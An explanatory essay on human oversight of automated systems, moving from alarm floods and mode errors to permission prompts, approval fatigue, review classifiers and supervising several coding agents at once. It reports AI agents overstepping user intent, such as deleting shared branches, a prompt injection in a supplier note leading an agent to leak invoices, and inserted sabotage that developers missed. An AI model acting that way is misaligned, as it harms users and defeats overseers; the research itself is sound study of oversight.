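Because investigators know how an accident ended, they can go through a log of 100 alarms and pick out the one that mattered, which the operators could not do. Woods and colleagues say most accident reports contain some version of the statement that all the necessary data were available but nobody could put them together. They think this statement describes the problem, since a person can have access to data and still be unable to find what is significant in them. Investigators also can't prove from an accident report that fewer alarms would have saved the plant, because they don't see the many alarm floods that crews handled without harm and can't rerun the accident with a better display.

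A similar argument counts against suppressing alarms, because one that a designer classed as redundant may turn out to matter years later. In a study by Fink and colleagues (1992), operators missed half as many unusual alarms after a shutdown when the display hid the usual ones as they did with ordinary tiles. But one operator objected that the timing of the usual alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. If "low flow" always follows "pump stopped" within seconds, its absence is a clue, which a crew can't notice if the display hides that alarm.

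Alarm designers reply that showing every alarm also hides information, because operators stop reading. They recommend suppressing alarms, which keeps them available, and filtering one out altogether only if it has no use for monitoring, diagnosis or response. The Norwegian experiment gives them some support. Across all 16 scenarios, the operators found no important alarms among those the rules had removed. Ten of the 12 operators preferred hiding these alarms to showing them on a separate low-priority screen, which they thought might distract them or be read by mistake.

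The reply holds for disturbances that designers have thought of, which are the only ones a simulator can present. Several operators worried that the strongest alarm reduction might remove something important, and one wanted it only if the logic was completely correct. Operators can reach a suppressed alarm only by calling up another page, and busy operators, who already see just a small part of the plant at a time, are the least likely to do that. Keeping the most important alarms permanently in view, on tiles that no rule can suppress, solves this problem for faults whose importance is known in advance. For other faults, operators need a view of the process itself. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* adds that how well a display works can depend on the operator's strategy for responding to alarms, so a plant has to train its operators as well as provide the display.

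The Norwegian operators also objected to changing modes during an event. If someone changed the level of alarm thinning, a colleague might think a different level was active. Someone who believed the computer was showing every alarm, when it was holding back three quarters of them, could mistake a quiet screen for a sign that little was wrong.

### What a mode error is

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. For example, a driver makes a mode error by pressing the accelerator while the car is in reverse, thinking it is in forward gear. The driver knows what the pedal does and presses it on purpose, and is wrong only about which gear the car is in. Mode errors therefore differ from slips, such as pressing the wrong pedal, and from not knowing what reverse gear does.

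Adding modes to a system gives its operator more ways to confuse one mode with another. A system with *n* modes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to confuse, which is one pair for two modes and 15 for six. Having several independent mode switches multiplies the number of combinations. Some modes also come up so rarely that the operator gets little practice in them.

Modes that the system changes by itself are harder still. If only the operator can change the mode, remembering one's own last action is enough. If a sensor reading, a timer or a colleague can change it too, the operator has to keep checking. Suppose such changes come at random, once in 30 minutes on average, and the operator last looked ten minutes ago. The chance that the mode has changed since then is

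$$1 - e^{-10/30} \approx 28\%$$

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits, where the automation can switch modes when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed. In their 1995 paper, "How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?", they argued that keeping track of modes takes attention, and that it takes more as the automation does more without the pilot's direct command. A small label showing the current mode helps only if the pilot looks at it at the right moment.

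### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the destroyer's crew thought they had lost steering. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the official abstract in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

The USS John S McCain had several stations from which sailors could steer or control the engines. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* describes how steering passed by accident from the helm to the neighbouring lee helm station while the crew were rearranging these controls. The helmsman then found that the helm no longer steered the ship, though the steering worked throughout and was now controlled from the lee helm. This closely fits the definition of a mode error,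 because turning the wheel is the right action when the helm has control and does nothing when it doesn't.

The accident became possible because the steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers and let another station take over steering without the helm's agreement. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the port and starboard throttles were then at different settings, so the engines pushed the ship unevenly. Sailors at a further steering station at the stern then briefly turned the rudder to port. The NTSB also faulted the decision to rearrange critical controls so close to other ships.

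Even so, the NTSB listed the mode only as a contributing factor. It named the US Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, since this led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also cited the crew's failure to follow the emergency steps for a loss of steering, which required them to warn nearby ships. Singapore's investigators likewise concluded that the crew didn't recognise how control moved between stations and probably lacked the necessary knowledge of the system, according to Naval Today's *'Sudden turn' of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*.

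Interface and training are hard to separate here, because operators need more training to safely use a control system whose state is easy to misread. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB's finding that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". In August 2019, officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, starting the following summer.

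### Permission modes

Permission modes expose developers to the same kind of error, because a request can have different results in different modes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a vague request like "delete the files we no longer need" is safe, because the developer expects a prompt before the agent deletes anything and can correct the choice then. In auto mode, the reviewing model may allow the deletion because the developer asked for it. In the loosest mode, the agent just deletes the files. A developer who types the vague request while wrongly believing the session is in Manual mode makes a mode error.

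The opposite mistake only wastes time. A developer who believes the agent is in auto mode may go to lunch and come back to find it waiting at its first permission prompt.

Silence from an agent is as ambiguous as a lack of alarms on a screen that shows only some of them. An agent that asks nothing is probably only reading if it is in Manual mode, but in auto mode it may be editing files and running commands with the reviewing model's approval. Someone with approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as prompts pile up, may welcome the silence and not ask why the prompts have stopped.

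Claude Code also has some of the features that make modes hard to track. It has six modes, so a developer with three sessions open can face 216 combinations (6 × 6 × 6). Because a project's settings override personal ones, the starting mode can change when a developer switches projects. In plan mode, Shift+Tab leaves the mode while the agent is planning, but approves the plan once the agent decides it is finished. A developer who looks away for a moment and then presses Shift+Tab to leave may approve a plan without having read it.

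The design allows these errors, but there appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an investigation tracing damage to a user's misjudgment of an agent's permission mode. Such cases would be hard to establish even if they were common. After a ship collision, an investigating agency can reconstruct the state of the controls and interview the crew. When an agent deletes the wrong files on a developer's laptop, the developer usually restores them and carries on. A useful incident record would need the actual mode at the time of each action, which a log can supply, and the mode the user thought was active, which someone has to ask about soon afterwards, before hindsight changes the answer.

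## Can a person oversee an AI agent by approving its steps?

In Manual mode, Claude Code checks each action the agent proposes against the permission rules. If no rule settles the matter, the developer sees a prompt with the command or proposed edit and can allow it once, allow it and tell the program not to ask again about such commands, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent often looks for another way to do the job.

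Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also asks for approval, but at a different point. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. According to OpenAI, it needs approval for actions such as running a command with wider permissions, editing files outside the permitted folders, and visiting a new website.

There are good reasons for an agent to ask for approval before it acts. The developer gets a chance to prevent harm, which matters most when the action can't be undone, such as sending a password file to a stranger's server. The developer also knows what they meant by the request, which files matter, and whether a database is a test copy or the real one. And nobody has to list in advance every way an agent can go wrong, which Mitchell and colleagues think is impossible for a general-purpose agent.

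All this assumes that the person reads the prompt and can judge it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, concluded that overseeing an agent effectively requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it is doing, having real control over it, and stepping in on time. A permission prompt gives the person control and a chance to step in on time. But it often shows very little of what the agent has been doing, and the person must already know the agent's abilities and limits.

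### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in because nearly every prompt is about a harmless command, so reading carefully delays the agent and almost never changes the answer.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancelled out the speed that was the reason for using an agent. People probably overstate their own care in a survey, so the true share who read requests carefully may be lower.

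Usage data show how often people approve an agent's steps, but not whether they read them first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a careful reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Measuring how carefully people review prompts requires inserting commands that they ought to refuse.

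### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, responded to permission prompts. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

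The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue within the session explains only part of this failure. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so breaks or a limit on the number of prompts would not fix most of the problem. The testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. Some of the later decline may also reflect which testers got that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

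The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about 0.6 percentage points.

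A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. This assumes that a person working behind a classifier would behave like the testers, which the study didn't examine. Such a person would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, or assume that the classifier had already dealt with the danger.

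### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results a week before making auto mode the default on most plans. The developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he also noted that the classifier would have let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

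The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Both would make them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them probably made them more careful. The net effect is unknown.

A catch rate also doesn't measure how often safe actions are wrongly blocked, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, reports that the version of the classifier in use at the time wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, or about 40. That version worked in two stages. The first was fast and had been instructed to err on the side of blocking, and by itself it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.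 The second, slower stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic published no matching figure for how often the testers refused safe commands.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

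These 52 cases were unlike the commands in the controlled study. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code), and the agent set out to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users know what they meant by a request, so the study with the testers doesn't settle whether an attentive user would do better than the classifier on cases like these. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

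Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will involve live systems more often and offer more chances to damage them.

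OpenAI has made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI, sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Like the 97% for people, the 99% is a poor measure of review quality.

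### People catch more when danger is common

In other experiments people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse every action that an AI assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time. They may have wanted some of the actions they allowed, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

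scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55% of these.

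| Setting | Share of requests that people should refuse | Refused correctly | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, coding tasks | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Volunteers, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Lay people, simulated day | 39% | 59.6% | 6% |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 66% | Up to 59% for some commands |

The studies differ in their participants, their tasks and what they count as dangerous, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the testers, who each saw only one dangerous command, did far worse than everyone else. This fits the idea that people look for danger only when they have reason to expect it. Players of the browser game were told to watch for threats and then saw many. Developers at work are more like the testers, because almost all the commands they see are harmless. Laboratory studies in which a third or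 half of the requests are dangerous therefore probably overstate how well permission prompts protect people.

### What a prompt doesn't show

Even an alert reader may be unable to judge a command from its text. In the browser game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that reached beyond the task, for example to read stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text was in the agent's log, just above the prompt.

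*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Sometimes a step looks safe on its own but is dangerous because of an earlier one. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the user can see the problem only by connecting this request with the copying several steps earlier.

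When the prompt repeated the user's restriction and described the file's contents, volunteers approved 24.2% of the forbidden requests instead of 55%. They also took about twice as long over each decision (a median of 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3), found the work more demanding, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only 20 people and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. At these speeds, someone who answered 100 such prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, so prompts this detailed are practical only if there are few of them.

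### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The two figures measure different things, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach. The 39% does show that people consider whether to approve a plan, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a dangerous one, because nobody planted dangerous plans to test this.

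A plan is easier for a user to respond to than a request to run a shell command. It describes the work in ordinary language, and developers have opinions about how their own software should change. It also arrives once per task, before the agent has built anything, so changing direction is still easy. A user reviewing a shell command has to decide whether it is safe, which it nearly always is, while a user reviewing a plan has to decide whether it matches what they want, which only they can answer.

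This suggests asking people about aims and leaving most commands to a classifier, which is better than people at spotting danger in the text of a command and doesn't tire. Some products already work partly this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which a person decides once on a plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of its finished changes.

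Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent sticks to it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Something still has to compare the agent's actions with the request, and the classifier sometimes gets this wrong.

The classifier could pass doubtful cases to the user. Yan tested this with a second group of 44 people. A model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, at least over a session this short. A third group could write standing rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time.

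People do seem to distinguish between kinds of action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The researchers recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo the action, and that tools give stronger warnings when the user can't. Neither study tested that design, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess.

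A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues think users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user might want to forbid anything that requires a password, not just reading one password file.

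### Oversight outside the prompt

A defender of current practice can reply that permission prompts were never the main form of oversight. Someone who approves commands without reading them may still plan the task carefully, stop the agent when it goes wrong, and test and review the result. On this view, the 97% approval rate shows only that people put their effort into other kinds of oversight.

Usage data give this some support. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic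 interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when needed. Users also interrupt when they change their minds, though, so an interruption doesn't always mean they caught a fault.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked developers directly how they oversee their agents. They interviewed 17 regular users of software agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight:

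- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions.
- They then plan the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces that they can test separately.
- While the agent works, they could watch it, but they rarely do, and most never look at its written reasoning unprompted.
- Afterwards, they review and correct the result.

The interviewees talked most about the last of these, and also took shortcuts there. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and many skimmed the changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer who had known the programming language Go for less than a month released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

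Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent produces. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. But interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring easier to skip, but agents now often work for hours.

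Later review also comes too late for some actions. A developer can reverse a bad edit if the project keeps earlier versions, but can't recall a password that the agent has already sent. Later review therefore works better for faulty code than for leaks and deletions.

### Faults that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. They said they often accepted plausible results without much checking, and some noticed only afterwards that they had done so. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

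The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it, question the agent and run supplied checks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was visibly wrong, because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it was silently wrong, because it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

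In one task, the program had to total each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. The paper gives no comparable rate for the visible failures, where participants needed a passing check before they could hand in the work.

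Dissanayake and colleagues separate feeling careful and being active from effective oversight, which is oversight that detects the faults it is meant to detect. Confidence was a poor guide. In 79% of the cases where people missed a silent fault and rated their confidence, they gave it four or five out of five. Activity was not much better:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
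| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

Two more people fixed the fault without this kind of targeted checking. The largest drop in numbers was between people who checked something and people who checked the right thing. Those who checked the wrong thing typically reran an example or asked the agent to review its own code. Five people had the proof of the fault on their screen and didn't recognise it.

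Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding and repairing a fault itself takes time.

These were short exercises with planted faults, and one participant said that a high-stakes task would have received more checking. People might catch more or fewer faults in real projects, where the stakes are higher but there is also much more code to read. The result gives the reply mixed support. The 39% catch rate is well above the testers' 13.6%, although the tasks were very different, and most silent faults still remained in the finished work.

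A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If this result holds up, a single success undoes most of the caution that a failure produces, and agents that are usually right will produce such successes often.

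## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

A developer needs several minutes to check an agent's work properly, so each extra agent leaves less time for the others. Researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they studied people controlling several robots. They called the number of machines one person can keep usefully working the fan-out, and found a simple formula for it that also fits AI agents. With the available figures for coding agents, the formula gives about three agents for a developer who makes quick checks and fewer than two for one who checks carefully.

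### Time alone and time with a person

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can manage alone. In their example, a robot accepts a compass direction, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops and waits. Its neglect time (*NT*) is how long the user can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time (*IT*) is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up the fraction *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of the user's time, and the fan-out (*FO*) is the number of such fractions that fit into one person's full attention:

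$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a coding agent works for 10 minutes before it needs its developer, who then spends 2 minutes on it. While it works, the developer can attend to five other agents for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can keep running) is 10/2 + 1 = 6. If the developer checks the work carefully and needs 5 minutes, the fan-out drops to 10/5 + 1 = 3. If the developer spends only 10 seconds on each finished job, the fan-out rises to 61, so a high fan-out may mean only that the developer isn't checking the work.

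Better agents work alone for longer, which raises the fan-out as long as the interaction time stays the same. But a longer run usually leaves more to check. If checking takes half as long as the run, the fan-out is three whether the run lasts ten minutes or ten hours. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about a robot instructed in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing.

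### Tests with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots. All the robots had the same controls but differed in ability. Simple ones stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots slid past small obstacles, and "plan" robots planned a route around whatever they could sense nearby. On average, people kept 1.46 simple robots, 2.94 bounce robots or 5.11 plan robots moving at once. The time a robot stayed active after each command rose in about the same proportion, so the attention each robot needed, calculated from the two figures, hardly changed. The formula predicts this when the robots improve and the controls stay the same.

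Olsen and Wood then cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so people had to scroll around the maze. The calculated attention per robot rose by 25 to 46%, and the number of plan robots that people kept moving fell from 5.11 to 3.97. The keyhole effect, which makes operators miss things in a single plant, also reduces the number of machines they can run.

The researchers first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. This gave much longer times than people allowed in practice. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones. Likewise, how long an AI agent can work alone is a poor guide to how long a particular developer will leave it alone.

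Interaction time isn't constant either. When Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots slower, people kept more of them moving (4.44 at the lowest speed, 1.62 at the highest), but each robot needed about 40% more attention. They attribute this to the extra time a person with more robots spends deciding which one needs help and recalling what it was doing. A formula with a fixed interaction time therefore overestimates how many robots one person can supervise as the numbers grow.

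### Waiting, recalling and not noticing

The example with six agents assumes that each agent needs help just as the developer finishes with the previous one, so the developer is always busy and no agent waits. Real agents often need help at the same time. If runs and interventions vary randomly in length around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes, about four of the six agents are working on average, according to a standard queueing calculation. An agent that stops waits an average of nearly three minutes before the developer gets to it.

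Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured such waits. Their 12 participants, mostly military personnel and officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, in which 7 or 13 events forced a change of plan. A drone that needed attention waited an average of 82 seconds if the operator was already working on its problem, 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds if the operator had not noticed the problem. They counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else, so the longest delays, on average, came when people had time to spare.

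They corrected the formula by adding the last two kinds of waiting, *WT*, to the interaction time, which already includes the first:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. It fell by 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

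In the coding example, three minutes of waiting would cut the fan-out from six to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. But the corrected formula treats a machine's waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This suits drones, which can fly into danger while they wait. A coding agent that keeps working when it needs correcting is more worrying than one that has stopped to ask a question. The stopped agent does no damage, so a developer might accept some idle agents and run more of them.

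Cummings and Mitchell also wanted to measure how long operators took to get back into a task after switching, but they couldn't separate this from the rest of the interaction time because the software recorded when someone clicked on a drone, not when they understood its situation. Developers also have to get back into a task when they return to an agent. One person Long and colleagues interviewed came back to a window and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent. If recalling the task adds one minute to each 2-minute visit, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 4.3.

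The most serious gap concerns faults that don't prompt a request for help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task also looks busy, and then reports success. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitoring system warned developers, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A fault that nobody notices adds no interaction time to the formula, so missed faults make the fan-out look higher.

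### Reading everything the agents write

Careful supervision could in principle mean reading all of an agent's output. Agents write several times faster than people read, though how much faster depends on what one counts.

Long and colleagues took the writing speeds from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. The reading speed comes from a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, which put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute (about 5.3 tokens a second).

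Dividing one speed by the other overstates the gap. The token counts include the model's private reasoning, which the developer can't read in the logs because it is encrypted. This reasoning makes up about 41% of Codex's output. The speeds also leave out the time agents spend waiting for tools.

Zhu and colleagues' published totals allow a fairer estimate. An average request produced about 4,800 tokens and took 4.3 minutes. Reading that many tokens takes about 15 minutes, or about 9 without the private reasoning, if it makes up the same share as it does for Codex. A reader would need two to three and a half times as long as the agent took, rather than six to nine times.

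The 4.3-minute average also provides a measured value for unattended time in the formula. The fan-out is then 3.2 if each request takes 2 minutes of attention, and 1.9 if it takes 5. These attention times are still assumptions, and a few very long runs raise the average. Agents may also run longer now than in these sessions, which ended in June 2026.

### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, studied how developers use several agents and whether a better interface helps. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 developers, half of them research interns. Most ran two to four sessions at once. Nobody had ever watched more than eight, although one person had sent small separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers had usually started a second agent because they were tired of waiting for the first.

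All 14 described extra work coordinating and monitoring the agents. Most split the work so that no two agents touched the same files, because sorting out conflicting changes could take longer than doing the tasks one after another. Half kept written notes of the decisions made in each session. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance. They still often failed to notice when an agent had stopped with a question or an error. Cummings and Mitchell had found the same unnoticed waits with drones.

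The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside a developer's usual tools and has three parts:

- A planning view shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order of work, by default for three agents.
- A log keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length summary, and one-line updates.
- A dashboard shows a card for each task. The card blinks if the agent asks something, meets an error or goes quiet for a long time. If the agent reports that it has finished, the card tells the developer to check the result.

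In August 2026, 16 developers from the company tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each spent up to 20 minutes with it on one small app and up to 20 minutes without it on another, using GitHub's Copilot agent both times. Each app came with six tickets, or short descriptions of a feature to build. The researchers varied whether developers used ParallelPilot first or second, and on which app.

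| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
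| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot and used about one more agent at peak. They also completed 36% more tickets, a number that could not have risen much further because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six. The small gains in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest real improvement, but nothing in the ratings suggests a gain as large as the gain in noticing. Nine participants found the output equally easy to verify with or without ParallelPilot, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

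In terms of the formula, ParallelPilot shortened the unnoticed waits and the time spent recalling each task, but did little to shorten the time a developer needs to judge the work. Some participants thought they understood the work less well with the tool. Without it, they had to work out again what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which was tedious but kept them familiar with the work. One said the tool made them tend to keep moving forward and less likely to inspect anything deeply. Two others felt they had been thinking less hard.

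The experiment did not require anyone to review code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched an actual change in the program, but did not measure how many faults the participants missed. The 63% advantage therefore mostly reflects how well people kept agents busy. A ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket had also needed five minutes of careful review, during which the developer did nothing else, the advantage would have shrunk to about 20%.

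### Does supervising AI wear people out?

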